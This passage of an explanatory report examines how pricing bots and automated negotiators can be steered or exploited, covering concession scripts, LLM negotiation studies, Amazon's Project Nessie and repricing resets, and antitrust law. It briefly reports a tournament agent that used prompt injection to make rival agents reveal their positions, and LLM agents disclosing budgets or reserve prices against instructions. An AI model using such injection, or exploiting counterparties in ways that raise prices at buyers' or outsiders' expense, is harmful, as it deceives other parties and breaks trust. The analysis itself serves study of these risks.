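A capable agent may not find this strategy unaided. Bichler and colleagues' language-model agent and its rival, a no-regret learner that used regret matching, together made only 16 per cent of a monopolist's profit. The best random pricing policy in that market would have yielded about 70 per cent in the long run, according to the formula that matches Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' computer results. The agent held its price at the ceiling for a time, but doing so only makes a seller easy to undercut. Random prices work because they leave the learner nothing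 to gain from charging less.

### Measuring harm to people outside the game

Most shaping experiments include only two players, so they can measure how much the opponent loses but not the effect on outsiders such as buyers. The word "cooperation" can therefore mislead when applied to prices.

The map sellers face a prisoner's dilemma if each can charge only $4 or $6, and for them "cooperating" means keeping the price high.

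| Prices | Sellers' daily profits | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $4 | $32 each | $64 |
| One charges $4, the other $6 | $40 and $24 | $52 |
| Both charge $6 | $36 each | $36 |

If an experiment scored only the sellers, the last row would get the best score, although it is the worst outcome for buyers. Two copies of an agent that had learned to cooperate in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma might produce that outcome if their developer moved them to a market.

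Extortion would have a different effect on the sellers but much the same effect on buyers. With an extortion factor of 3, an extortioner in this market could make $36.80 a day while its fully cooperating opponent made $33.60. Consumer surplus would be $39.20. Both sellers would make more than under competition, so a test that measured only the opponent's losses would detect no harm.

Experiments with more players come closer to measuring such effects. Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023), in *Leading the Pack*, tested shapers in four games with three to five players. They measured the players' total payoff and how the shapers did compared with the naive learners. A single shaper often raised the total above what naive learners achieved alone, though the gain shrank as the number of players grew. In every three-player game, the shaper exploited the others.

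The separate scores matter because the total doesn't show which players lose out. One game involved clearing snow from a shared road, which only one player needed to do. Adding more shapers raised the total payoff because the shapers became better at leaving the work to a naive learner. In the prisoner's dilemma, the total was highest when about a third of the players were shapers, and it fell when they were the majority.

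Souly and colleagues counted only the players' payoffs. To measure effects on third parties, researchers would also need to include someone who makes no moves but whose payoff depends on what the players do, as consumer surplus depends on the map sellers' prices. They would have to report that payoff separately and compare it with the result when a naive learner replaces the shaper, so that they could distinguish harm caused by steering from harm that would have happened anyway.

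Methods for larger groups do not automatically provide such a measure. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes one such method, Advantage Alignment. It makes an agent more likely to choose actions that benefit the others when the agent has been doing better than expected, and less likely when it has been doing worse. The formula adds up the effects on every other agent in the game, so if all the agents are sellers, it leaves out the cost to buyers.

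*Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* points out that a single player has very limited control over the others in a large group. A shaper may therefore be less dangerous in a crowded market than in a two-player experiment, unless most of its rivals follow the same simple rule.

Replacing the third party with another learning player would not solve the measurement problem. An extortioner has to leave its opponent better off than under mutual defection, or the opponent will eventually stop cooperating. Buyers have no such protection, because the sellers don't need their cooperation to keep prices high. Buyers can only buy less, and sellers charging the monopoly price have already allowed for that.

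## Exploiting scripted negotiators

Firms often haggle with their suppliers, and some have automated the process. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Walmart, which in 2022 adopted a platform to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff could not have handled one by one. The simplest automated negotiators follow a script that fixes when to concede and by how much. An opponent who works out the script can get a better price without being persuasive.

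### How a concession script works

*Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents* (Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, 1998) describes such scripts in detail. Its motivating example is a process at British Telecom in which agents for the sales, design, legal and surveying departments would bargain over work they did for each other.

A buying script has a *reserve price*, which is the most it will pay, and a deadline after which it breaks off the talks. It also has a *concession curve*, which sets how its offers rise from the opening price to the reserve price:

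offer in round *t* = *m* + *c*(*t*) × (*M* − *m*)

*c*(*t*) = *k* + (1 − *k*) × (*t*/*T*)¹ᐟᵝ

Here *m* is the bottom of the buyer's price range, *M* is the reserve price, *T* is the deadline and *c*(*t*) is the share of the range that the script has conceded so far. *k* sets the opening offer, and β sets the timing of the concessions. If β is 1, the offers rise in equal steps. If β is below 1, the script concedes little until shortly before the deadline, which negotiators call a *Boulware* tactic. If β is above 1, the script concedes early.

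Before sending each offer, the script compares it with the seller's latest demand and accepts the demand if it is at least as good for the buyer.

### Waiting for the deadline

Suppose a hospital uses a script to buy crates of saline. The script opens at $60 a crate and rises in equal steps to its limit of $100 over ten rounds, so it offers $80 in round five. A supplier that didn't know the script might settle there, making $30 a crate if each one costs it $50.

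An agent that knows the script can demand $100 in every round. The script accepts in round ten because its own next offer would be $100. The supplier makes $50, and the hospital pays $20 more for the same crate.

A tougher curve would not have saved the hospital any money:

| Round | Holds out (β = 0.2) | Equal steps (β = 1) | Concedes early (β = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | $60.00 | $60.00 | $60.00 |
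| 1 | $60.00 | $64.00 | $85.24 |
| 5 | $61.25 | $80.00 | $94.82 |
| 9 | $83.62 | $96.00 | $99.17 |
| 10 | $100.00 | $100.00 | $100.00 |

All three curves end at the buyer's reserve price. Faratin and colleagues note that Boulware tactics assume a narrow price range, so that the last offer is not much worse for the buyer than the first. Here the range is $40, so the last offer is much worse. The shape of the curve matters more when waiting costs the supplier money. If each round cost it $5, it would do best to take $60 at once from either of the two slower scripts. But two programs can get through ten rounds in seconds, so the supplier may lose little by waiting.

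The agent still has to find out when to stop. Offers of $60, $64 and $68 show the size of the steps, but a script that stopped at $80 in round five would make the same three offers. If the agent waits too long, the supplier loses the sale and the $30 it could have made by settling at $80. Two later sales at $100 would more than make up for that loss, so a supplier that deals with the same script every month can afford to experiment.

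Programmers already build negotiating agents that adapt to how an opponent concedes. *ChargingBoul* (2025) describes a tournament agent that estimates this pattern from the opponent's offers. The agent makes no extra concessions to an opponent that concedes readily, on the assumption that the opponent will eventually agree. Late in the talks, it lowers its demands if the opponent has held out, so an opponent that concedes slowly can get a better deal when both sides seek agreement before time runs out.

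### Scripts that copy the other side's concessions

Faratin and colleagues also describe imitative rules, which they suggest as protection against exploitation. Under one of them, leaving aside an optional random adjustment, the hospital would raise its offer by as many dollars as the supplier had just lowered its asking price. The supplier would gain nothing by waiting, because the hospital would raise its offer only after the supplier made a concession.

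The supplier can choose a higher opening demand instead. If it opens at $100 and the hospital at $60, and each then matches the other's concessions, they meet at $80. If the supplier opens at $140, they meet at $100. The supplier loses nothing by making the larger concessions, since it never expected to get $140. As with a price-matching bot, copying the other side's moves protects the hospital against one tactic but lets the supplier influence the final price.

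A script can also take a weighted average of the two rules. If the hospital's script gives three-quarters of the weight to its timetable and a quarter to imitation, a supplier that never concedes still gets an offer of nearly $99 in round ten.

### What happens when AI agents negotiate

Recent experiments have mostly had language models negotiate with each other. They show how much a better negotiator can gain, but they are only indirect evidence about scripted negotiators.

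In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over real products, including electronics, vehicles and homes. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew an estimate of the wholesale cost, and the buyer had a budget. To find out what a weaker agent costs its user, the researchers compared 39 negotiations that ended in a deal under every pairing. The table shows some of the results, with two copies of DeepSeek-R1, a strong negotiator, as the baseline.

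| Buyer | Seller | Average discount from the retail price | Average payment compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | 2% higher |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1% higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | 7% lower |

A weak seller lost much more than a weak buyer. But the average payment was over $1.2 million in every pairing, so the last column mostly reflects the most expensive properties.

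Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) found a similar gap when agents traded real belongings. For one week, Claude models bought and sold on behalf of 69 Anthropic employees, who could not intervene. The company ran four versions of the market at once. Every agent used Claude Opus 4.5 in two of them, and in the other two each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. The same person paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

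The participants barely noticed the difference between the two models' deals. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people represented by Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 11 preferred Haiku's results, although they could compare the two. A firm that keeps paying $100 because of its script may be just as slow to notice a problem, especially if it never learns that it could have paid $80.

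In both experiments the weaker side was a weaker model, not a fixed script. A script could be easier or harder to exploit than a weaker model. A patient opponent can push a script to its reserve price but no further, whereas Zhu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B agreed to pay more than its budget in nearly 12 per cent of cases.

#### Habits that work like rules

Language models also have habits that an opponent could learn. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, sellers often asked early how much the buyer could spend. Many buyers told them, although they had been instructed not to unless necessary, and some then paid more than the retail price. Buyers with the largest budgets also bargained less, and their average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller than the best average at any other budget level. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) reports that several OpenAI models acting as sellers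 disclosed their lowest acceptable price early, against instructions.

The clearest habit appeared in *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study of a simulated market. Agents for up to 100 customers ordered from agents for 300 restaurants or contractors. The customers' agents accepted the first proposal they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the market, and hardly ever accepted the third. A business could exploit this by replying faster, without offering a better meal or a lower price. The customers' agents were language models, and even strong ones had this habit.

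#### Why knowing the other side may not be enough

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told agents what the other side wanted. The agents understood the information and referred to it early in their reasoning, but it did not reliably get them better deals. The informed side often made concessions for little in return. This result doesn't suggest that scripts are safe, because waiting out a script's timetable takes much less skill than trading several terms against each other.

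Being stubborn is riskier against a language model than against a script, because the model may walk away at any time. Vaccaro and colleagues ran a tournament in which people from around the world wrote instructions for agents that bargained over a chair, a tenancy and a job. The first version of the study covers about 120,000 negotiations between agents instructed by 253 people, and Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that the published version covers more than 180,000. Every agent in the first version ran on GPT-4o-mini rather than a fixed script, and only their instructions differed.

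Agents instructed to be warm reached more deals but got less from them, while agents instructed to be dominant got more when they reached a deal. The agent that claimed the most value used *prompt injection*, slipping commands into its messages to make its opponents reveal their positions. That is closer to hacking than to waiting for a scripted concession. Its opponents rated it among the worst 4 per cent of agents to deal with, which kept it from winning the overall prize. The winner planned each negotiation in detail beforehand, reached a deal 81 per cent of the time and still claimed more value than 93 per cent of its rivals.

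Instructions mattered much less in Project Deal. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for sellers' higher asking prices. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a follow-up in which agents traded employees' books, the choice of model again mattered more than the instructions.

### How people outside the deal can lose

None of these experiments measured harm to anyone outside the negotiations. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) comes closer by studying bargaining among several parties, where one party's move changes what the others can do, but it examines only the bargaining group's welfare. The following account of how outsiders could lose is therefore based on reasoning rather than experimental evidence.

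#### Passing on the cost

If the hospital buys 50,000 crates a year, paying $100 instead of $80 costs it an extra $1 million. Who pays for this depends on how the hospital gets its money. If an insurer reimburses its costs, patients may pay through higher premiums. If the government does, taxpayers pay. If the hospital receives a fixed sum for each treatment, it has to absorb the loss, perhaps by hiring fewer nurses.

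A hospital that can pass on the whole cost has little reason to fix its script. It is then in a similar position to the owner of a matching bot, except that the hospital gains nothing from the higher price.

Unless the hospital buys less saline, the supplier gains the $20 that patients or taxpayers lose. The same tactic can also help the public when the hospital uses it. If the hospital's agent waited for a supplier's selling script to reach its lowest price, the savings could reduce premiums, at the expense of the supplier's owners or staff.

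#### Trading on terms that the script ignores

Most contracts cover more than price. In Faratin and colleagues' model, an agent scores each term separately, multiplies each score by a weight that reflects the term's importance, and adds up the results:

total score = *w*₁*V*₁ + *w*₂*V*₂ + … + *wₙVₙ*

A term the designer left out effectively has a weight of zero, so the script will concede it in exchange for any improvement in a term it does score.

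Suppose the hospital's script scores offers only on price, and the supplier saves $6 a crate by delivering at three in the morning because the roads are empty. The supplier's agent offers a crate for $80 with daytime delivery or $78 with delivery at any hour. The script takes the cheaper offer. The hospital saves $2 and the supplier gains $4, but lorries now wake the people who live beside the loading bay. If the noise costs them more than $6 a crate, the arrangement does more harm than good.

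The agent could discover the gap by repeating an offer and changing only the delivery hours. If the script's replies don't change, it isn't scoring the hours. The supplier is steering the script only if the supplier would have kept to daytime deliveries for a buyer that objected to the noise. The neighbours suffer from the noise whether or not the supplier is steering the script.

Other terms could also shift burdens onto other people. A supplier might keep a smaller emergency stock, which would save money but could leave patients without saline in a shortage. It might switch to packaging that is cheaper to make but harder to recycle, and leave the city to deal with the waste.

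These trades may be harder to stop than simple overcharging, because both sides gain. The hospital's accounts show a saving of $2 a crate, and the neighbours may never learn why the lorries started coming at night. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly argues that purchasing agents' orders can affect rival sellers, or put workers at risk if the product matters for safety. Several systems may contribute to a harmful order, so it is hard to assign responsibility without a record of each decision. Unlike a clerk who misreads a page once, an agent repeats a mistake until someone corrects it, and the hospital's script would likewise ignore the delivery hour in every contract it negotiated.

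The hospital could add delivery hours to the script's score once someone complained. The supplier's agent could then look for another term that the script ignores.

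## Exploitation of pricing bots in real online shops

Two of the best-documented cases of sellers leading other sellers' bots come from Amazon, which sells its own stock alongside the goods of outside sellers. In one, Amazon itself allegedly led the bots with a tool called Project Nessie. In the other, small sellers on its marketplace did so with a built-in setting in their repricing software.

### What the FTC alleges about Project Nessie

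Most of what outsiders know about Nessie comes from the *Complaint* (2023) that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and a group of states filed against Amazon. It presents one side's case. It quotes Amazon's internal documents, but the FTC chose the quotations and no court has ruled on them yet. *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026) gives the trial date as March 29, 2027.

According to the FTC, Amazon began testing in the early 2010s whether other shops' pricing programs followed the prices of its own retail arm. Amazon found that "in many cases competitors match us at the higher price". This matching made shoppers less likely to find a lower price elsewhere.

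Amazon then built Nessie to choose which prices to raise. For each product, the tool estimated how likely the shop with the lowest price was to follow an increase. Amazon raised its price where the other shop was most likely to follow, and if that shop did, Amazon kept selling at the higher price. If it didn't, Amazon presumably lowered its price again, because the FTC describes the periods when Amazon was more expensive as temporary. The tool the FTC describes differs from a Q-learner in that it predicted the rival's response before Amazon raised a price.

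Amazon allegedly considered the risk worthwhile if rivals followed at least 20 per cent of the time. In the map sellers' example, even that low a rate could be profitable. Each time the leading site raises its price from $4 to $6, it loses $8 in the round before its rival responds. If the rival follows one increase in five, five attempts cost $40, and the successful one then earns an extra $4 a round. The leader breaks even after ten of those rounds, provided it abandons each failed attempt after a single round.

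The FTC dates the first use of Nessie to 2014 and alleges that Amazon turned it on and off at least eight times between 2015 and 2019. The tool usually ran around the clock, but Amazon paused it for the holiday shopping season and its Prime Day sale because of "increased media focus and customer traffic". In January 2017, Amazon allegedly made up for the holiday pause by running Nessie on twice as many products as before. It also widened the tool's use that year to help close a projected $450 million shortfall in operating profit. Amazon paused Nessie in 2019, while the FTC was investigating the company. In January 2022, according to the FTC, a senior executive asked about turning "our old friend Nessie" back on.

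Amazon limited how many products Nessie priced at any one time, and rotated them. The FTC alleges that shoppers still viewed Nessie's prices more than 400 million times in 2018. In April alone, they bought more than 8 million items at those prices, for almost $194 million.

At the higher prices, Amazon sold fewer items but made more money. The FTC puts the extra profit at $363 million in 2015. For 2016 to 2018, it cites Amazon's own calculation of over $1 billion. That total includes $334 million in 2018, of which nearly $57 million came from books. If April 2018 was a typical month, Amazon was making over $3 of extra profit on an average item priced at about $24.

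### Amazon's answer

Amazon disputes this account of what Nessie was for. Hadero (2023), in *Amazon collected $1 billion in extra profits using algorithm*, quotes Amazon spokesperson Tim Doyle as saying that the FTC had grossly mischaracterised an old tool. According to Doyle, Amazon used Nessie to try to stop its price matching from pushing prices unsustainably low. The project ran for a few years on some products and didn't work as intended, so Amazon scrapped it.

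Price matching can cause the problem that Doyle described. GeekWire reported an example from former employees who worked on the algorithm. When the retailer Target ended a sale, Amazon and other shops would stay at the sale price because they were still matching each other.

Suppose both map sites use matching bots, and a rival's weekend sale has left their prices at $3. The competitive price is $4, but neither bot will raise its price first. One site then replaces its bot with a tool like Nessie and raises its price to $4, and the other follows. The first site has steered the other, because its best price would have been only $3.75 if the other had stayed at $3. Buyers lose a bargain but pay no more than they would under ordinary competition. If the tool goes on to raise the price to $6, buyers pay the monopoly price.

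The same tool could do either, so where Nessie stopped raising prices matters more than why Amazon built it. The FTC alleges that Amazon was already selling the products at a profit before Nessie raised their prices. That doesn't settle the question, because a price can be profitable and still below the competitive price, as with the map at $3. According to the complaint, as quoted by GeekWire, Amazon deemed Nessie "an incredible success". This is hard to reconcile with Doyle's statement that the tool didn't work as intended, unless it raised profits without solving the problem Amazon built it to solve.

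The two sides agree that Nessie existed, that Amazon used it for some of its products for several years, and that it is no longer running. They disagree about its purpose and whether Amazon has abandoned or only paused it. The profit figures and the effect on other shops' prices remain allegations.

### Repricing tools first made goods cheaper

The evidence on small sellers comes from *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, a study by the economist Leon Musolff. He obtained data from a company that sets prices for outside sellers on Amazon. Whenever a seller changed a product's price, Amazon sent the company a notice listing up to 20 of the cheapest offers. The company received about 1.3 billion of these notices between August 2018 and March 2020, covering some 860,000 products.

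Musolff used an *event study*, which lines up sellers by the day they started using a repricing tool and tracks what happened before and after. It also adjusts for differences between offers and for changes that affected all offers on the same date. The table shows results from the study's online appendix, relative to three days before sellers started using the tool. Before then, sellers held the Featured Offer about 26 per cent of the time.

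| Days since the seller turned on the tool | Seller's own price | Price of the Featured Offer | Share of time the seller held the Featured Offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7.1% | +0.1% | +5.7 points |
| 5 | −9.2% | −1.4% | +9.9 points |
| 15 | −12.7% | −4.6% | +11.3 points |
| 30 | −14.7% | −6.2% | +9.5 points |
| 60 | −16.7% | −9.5% | +9.1 points |

The price changes are on a logarithmic scale, which slightly overstates the larger falls. On the first day, the tool cut the seller's price and won the Featured Offer more often, but the price most buyers paid hardly changed. That price fell over the following weeks, presumably because rivals responded. The study's main estimates, falls of 16.93 and 9.67 per cent, are close to the figures for day 60.

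Sellers had barely changed their prices in the two weeks before they turned on the pricing tool, so the drop did not continue an earlier trend. But sellers chose when to start, and some may have done so because they expected tougher competition, which would have lowered prices anyway. This is unlikely to explain a sudden drop on the first day, but it could explain some of the later decline.

### How a reset brings prices back up

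An undercutting bot does well against sellers who rarely change their prices, but it soon ends up at its minimum price when it competes with another undercutting bot. Repricing companies therefore developed *resetting* strategies, which regularly raise the price back to a high level in the hope that rivals will follow. This produces something like an Edgeworth price cycle.

Suppose two sellers offer the same desk lamp, which costs each of them $15. The first uses a resetting tool with a minimum price of $20 and a maximum of $28. The second uses a bot that undercuts the first by 25 cents. The bot responds quickly to a reset, but otherwise one of the two sellers cuts its price every half hour.

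| Time | Resetting seller | Undercutting bot |
|---|---|---|
| 4.00 a.m. | $28.00 | $19.75 |
| 4.15 a.m. | $28.00 | $27.75 |
| 8.15 a.m. | $26.00 | $25.75 |
| 12.15 p.m. | $24.00 | $23.75 |
| 4.15 p.m. | $22.00 | $21.75 |
| 8.15 p.m. until the next reset | $20.00 | $19.75 |

The resetting seller risks losing sales for 15 minutes while most customers are asleep. Without the reset, both prices would stay at their lowest, so someone who buys a lamp at 12.15 p.m. pays $4 more because of the reset. The seller is steering the bot, since the seller would gain nothing by charging $28 if the bot stayed at $19.75.

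Some tools reset as soon as a rival reaches their minimum price, while others follow a schedule. In an early draft of the study, Musolff identified 434,438 cycles that lasted about a day. Nearly all of their resets happened between 1 a.m. and 9 a.m. Chicago time, mostly around 4 a.m., when few people were shopping.

Many cycles are much faster. The draft describes two sellers of the same running shoe whose prices went through a ten-cent cycle about every hour and 40 minutes. Amazon was one of the sellers, and it was the first to raise its price again. Nothing in the data connects that to Nessie. At the average price in the cycle, the other seller would have kept about 35 per cent of the price as profit, even though Amazon was selling the same shoe.

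A seller can exploit rivals' pricing bots without learning their rules, because repricing tools offer the strategy as a built-in option. In the online appendix, Musolff reviews the tools of several repricing companies and finds that all offer undercutting and most offer some form of resetting. Informed's "Smart Price Reset" raises the price during the hours with the fewest past sales, "in order to help drive prices up". Sellers can set SellerSnap's "Yo-Yo" rule to charge the maximum price for 20 minutes every three hours.

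A resetting tool therefore follows rules too. Its designers worked out how undercutting bots respond, then sold the tool to sellers who may never have thought about it. An investigator who looked for a clever agent on the seller's side would find only that the seller had ticked a box in the tool's settings.

#### Do rivals really follow?

Sellers are more likely to turn on resetting where competition is toughest, so simply comparing products with and without it would be misleading. In the early draft, Musolff avoided this problem by using resets that sellers had scheduled but the repricing company failed to carry out because it had too many price changes to process. Whether a particular reset went ahead depended mostly on how busy the system was with unrelated products, so the failures were close to random.

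Musolff compared days with and without a completed reset for 831 products. On days with a reset, the resetting seller's price was about 7.7 per cent higher, competitors' prices were 1.2 per cent higher on average, and the Featured Offer was 1.9 per cent more expensive. Competitors responded much less than the lamp bot did, partly because many of them weren't using a bot that would follow a price increase.

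The longer-term effects were larger. The next table uses the same scale as before and comes from an event study of products with two to five competitive offers.

| Days since the seller began resetting | Resetting seller's highest daily price | Competitors' highest daily prices | Price of the Featured Offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +12.5% | −1.1% | 0.0% |
| 30 | +14.5% | +0.4% | +3.1% |
| 60 | +16.7% | +3.4% | +4.5% |
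| 90 | +18.1% | +7.8% | +8.1% |

Musolff estimates that competitors' prices and market prices eventually rose by 11.4 per cent. A bot can follow a reset within minutes, so its rule alone doesn't explain an increase that took three months. Some rivals may have raised their minimum prices once the price war eased, or started resetting as well. A slow increase is also more likely to have had causes unrelated to resetting.

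In more crowded markets, the effect on competitors was weaker and less clear. Musolff attributes this to the many sellers there who don't use repricing tools. Several undercutting bots can also block a reset if each one tracks the lowest price in the market, because they keep following each other.

### Where the market could end up

Musolff also built a model in which sellers choose between undercutting and resetting and then meet in pairs. Two undercutting bots drive the price down to cost. Two resetting bots do the same, because each can profit by pricing just below the other's cycle and neither can punish this. Prices keep cycling only when one bot undercuts and the other resets, and the resetting seller chooses the cycle's highest and lowest prices.

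If profits drop equally as the price moves above or below the monopoly price, the average price during the falling part of the cycle is exactly the monopoly price. For half of that time, buyers pay more than a cartel would charge. In the lamp example, a cycle between $20 and $28 would fit a monopoly price of $24.

If a share γ of sellers undercut and the rest reset, the chance that a pair contains one of each is 2γ(1 − γ). The average price across the whole market is therefore

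average price = cost + 2γ(1 − γ) × (monopoly price − cost)

With equal numbers of undercutting and resetting sellers, lamps would sell for $19.50 on average, halfway between the cost and the monopoly price. With four undercutting sellers for every resetting one, the average would be $17.88. Each strategy earns more when most rivals use the other, so the market doesn't move towards having only one kind of seller.

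In this model, prices can fall below their starting level while undercutting spreads, then rise above it as more sellers switch to resetting. The first few years of repricing tools would then show mostly the benefits, as the start of Xu's simulations does.

The prediction assumes that the available tools stay the same, but vendors keep changing them. It also assumes that sellers compete in pairs. The typical product in Musolff's data had eight offers, though fewer were competitive. Cycles were still rare when Musolff collected the data. The detection program found one in progress only about 2 per cent of the time, but it would have missed many because it counted only runs of at least four cycles with at least seven price cuts in each.

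### What buyers gained and lost overall

The FTC could obtain Amazon's internal documents, so it has evidence of what Amazon intended and how much it believed it was earning. But the FTC's account covers one company, and outsiders can't check the calculations behind the profit figures. Musolff's data cover many sellers and show how prices moved when a seller changed strategy, but contain little evidence of what the sellers were thinking. Musolff had sales and cost figures for only 4,035 of the offers in the repricing study, and those offers behaved differently from the rest.

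Neither source can therefore give the total effect on buyers, which depends on how many people bought at each price, including in other shops that followed, and on what the prices would otherwise have been. The alleged $1 billion is Amazon's own extra profit. It leaves out what shoppers overpaid at other shops, as the FTC points out, and the value of purchases that people gave up.

Buyers can lose much more than the leading site gains, seven times as much in the map example. The ratio for Nessie could be quite different, and if some prices really were stuck at an old sale price, part of the increase only ended a windfall for buyers.

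In a doctoral thesis, Bramante used a custom-built program to test how commercial repricing programs behave in a real marketplace. Many were less sophisticated than expected, and even simple ones could behave collusively under certain conditions.

Musolff's study also can't detect the central case of the two kettle shops, because steady matched prices look like ordinary competition. Musolff left matching out of the model for this reason. The study can detect resetting, which makes prices zigzag, but counting these cycles may understate how common the harm from steering is.

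For the strategies detectable in the study, the price cut from undercutting and the price rise from resetting almost cancel out. A market price that falls by 9.67 per cent and then rises by 11.4 per cent ends up about 0.6 per cent higher than it started. The comparison is rough because the two estimates come from different sets of products and the increase applies to markets with fewer than six serious competitors. Cycles were rare, so repricing tools probably still lowered the prices buyers paid across the marketplace as a whole in 2018 to 2020. However, buyers of products with a resetting seller and few competitors may have lost the whole benefit.

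## What competition law reaches, and how bots could be made harder to steer

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against price-fixing, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. If the owners of the two kettle shops met and agreed to charge $36, they could face criminal charges. If a bot copies the price instead, there is no agreement, because its owner decided alone to follow a rival's price.

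### Why the law asks for an agreement

In 1962 the legal scholar Donald Turner argued that courts should not punish tacit collusion. He reasoned that sellers consider their rivals' likely reactions even in a healthy market, so a ban would leave firms unable to tell which prices were legal. Richard Posner, later a federal judge, replied in 1969 that tacit collusion makes buyers overpay even without an explicit agreement between sellers. The courts sided with Turner, as Schwartz recounts. Posner eventually agreed, writing in a 2015 opinion that a ban on tacit collusion "of course is not the law, and probably shouldn't be".

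Judges also doubted that they could write a workable order. They can tell a cartel's members to stop talking to each other, but they can't sensibly tell a shop to set its prices without thinking about the shop next door. This objection is weaker when the seller uses a bot, because the bot's rule is written down and a judge could order the owner to change it.

### Four scenarios, and where Nessie falls

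In 2015, the legal scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke described four ways in which pricing software can keep prices high. Regulators and other scholars have widely adopted their classification. The last column follows Schwartz's reading of US law.

| Scenario | What happens | Does US law reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Messenger | People agree on prices and use software to carry out the agreement. | Yes, as ordinary price-fixing |
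| Hub and spoke | Competitors let the same supplier's program set their prices. | Only if they knowingly join a scheme to fix prices |
| Predictable agent | Each firm separately adopts software that reacts predictably, expecting prices to rise if the others do the same. | Not under the Sherman Act, but perhaps under the FTC's wider powers if it can show intent |
| Digital eye | Advanced programs learn to keep prices high without anyone intending it. | Probably not |

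Project Nessie, the tool Amazon allegedly used to lead other shops' bots to higher prices, comes closest to the predictable agent scenario. But in that scenario every firm expects the higher prices, whereas the FTC accuses only Amazon of intending them, and the other shops simply had bots that copied Amazon's prices.

Schwartz therefore adds a fifth scenario, the *gullible agent*, in which prices rise although neither firm meant them to. The kettle shops would be an example if the first shop's owner had told a learning program only to maximise profit.

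### What the Nessie ruling decided

The FTC challenged Nessie under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair methods of competition" and carries no criminal penalties. It did not accuse Amazon of price-fixing. Lawyers call this a *stand-alone* claim, because it doesn't depend on Amazon having broken any other antitrust law. Amazon asked the court to dismiss the claim, but Judge John H. Chun of the US District Court for the Western District of Washington refused in his *Sealed Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss & Plaintiffs' Motion to Bifurcate* (2024).

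Amazon argued that a court could not declare a new practice unfair before the FTC had done so in its own proceedings. Chun replied that the FTC Act lets the agency go straight to court, and that earlier cases supply a standard. Amazon also argued that the claim came too late, since Nessie was no longer running. Chun held that the FTC could still seek an order if the conduct was likely to recur. Amazon had allegedly repeatedly switched Nessie on and off and had discussed reviving it in 2022, which was enough at that stage.

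The central dispute was over Amazon's third argument. Amazon argued that it had set its own prices, that other firms had responded on their own, and that parallel pricing without an agreement is legal. Under *Ethyl*, the 1984 appeal ruling Chun applied, such conduct without an agreement can be unfair only if it shows some sign of oppressiveness, such as an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of an independent legitimate business reason. Chun found that the complaint sufficiently alleged an anticompetitive purpose. According to the FTC, Amazon had tested whether rivals would match its price increases, then concentrated on products where they did.

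A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss must assume the allegations are true. Chun therefore did not find that Nessie raised prices or that Amazon intended it to, and did not reject Amazon's explanation that the tool was meant to stop prices from falling too far. The ruling also did not rest on the FTC's 2022 policy statement, which takes a broad view of Section 5.

BCLP's *The FTC and State Case Against Amazon Highlights Risks and Impacts* (2024) describes the Nessie claim as the first stand-alone Section 5 claim that a federal court had upheld in over 40 years. BCLP is a law firm, and one of its partners had led the FTC's investigation, so it may be inclined to stress the ruling's importance. BCLP also notes that Chun did not discuss Amazon's market power in connection with Nessie. If other judges follow this approach, sellers smaller than Amazon could also break the law by steering bots.

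#### How much depends on intent

The FTC could allege a purpose because it had Amazon's internal documents. A firm that runs a Q-learner with profit as its only objective would leave no comparable record. If its managers later noticed what the program was doing and left it running, they would have the necessary intent, but Schwartz expects the FTC would struggle to prove it.

*Ethyl*'s other test, whether conduct has an independent business reason, might reach further. A price increase that is profitable only if a rival follows has no such reason, and it comes close to the definition of steering. A court could apply the test to a Q-learner without asking what anyone was thinking. But ordinary price leadership among a few large sellers would often fail it too, and the *Ethyl* court accepted that parallel pricing in such markets is legal. Judges may therefore hesitate to apply the test so broadly.

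The same lawsuit also challenges an Amazon bot that allegedly copied other sellers' price changes to the penny, in both directions, and never cut a price first. According to the complaint, the executive Jeff Wilke predicted that "prices will go up" because rivals would gain nothing from discounts. The FTC brought this claim under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which covers monopolies and doesn't require an agreement. Chun let it proceed. BCLP calls this the first time a court has held that copying rivals' prices can violate the Sherman Act without any claim of collusion. A small shop with a matching bot has no monopoly, so the ruling wouldn't apply to it.

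#### When the case goes to trial

Chun has postponed the trial from October 2026 (Fortune, 2024) to March 29, 2027 (MLex, *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027*, 2025). The last replies to pretrial requests are due on December 23, 2026, according to Rhodes. There will be no jury, so Chun will decide both the facts and the law.

The March trial's date and scope could still change. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* describes a dispute over whether the trial must move because a California judge called the January start of another Amazon case unrealistic. On October 16, 2026, Amazon asked Chun to dismiss part of the FTC's case, according to Action Network's *Tell the FTC and Your State Attorney General*, a campaign petition. Law360 reported in March 2025 that New Jersey and Pennsylvania had permanently lost their claims over Amazon's "price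 hike project".

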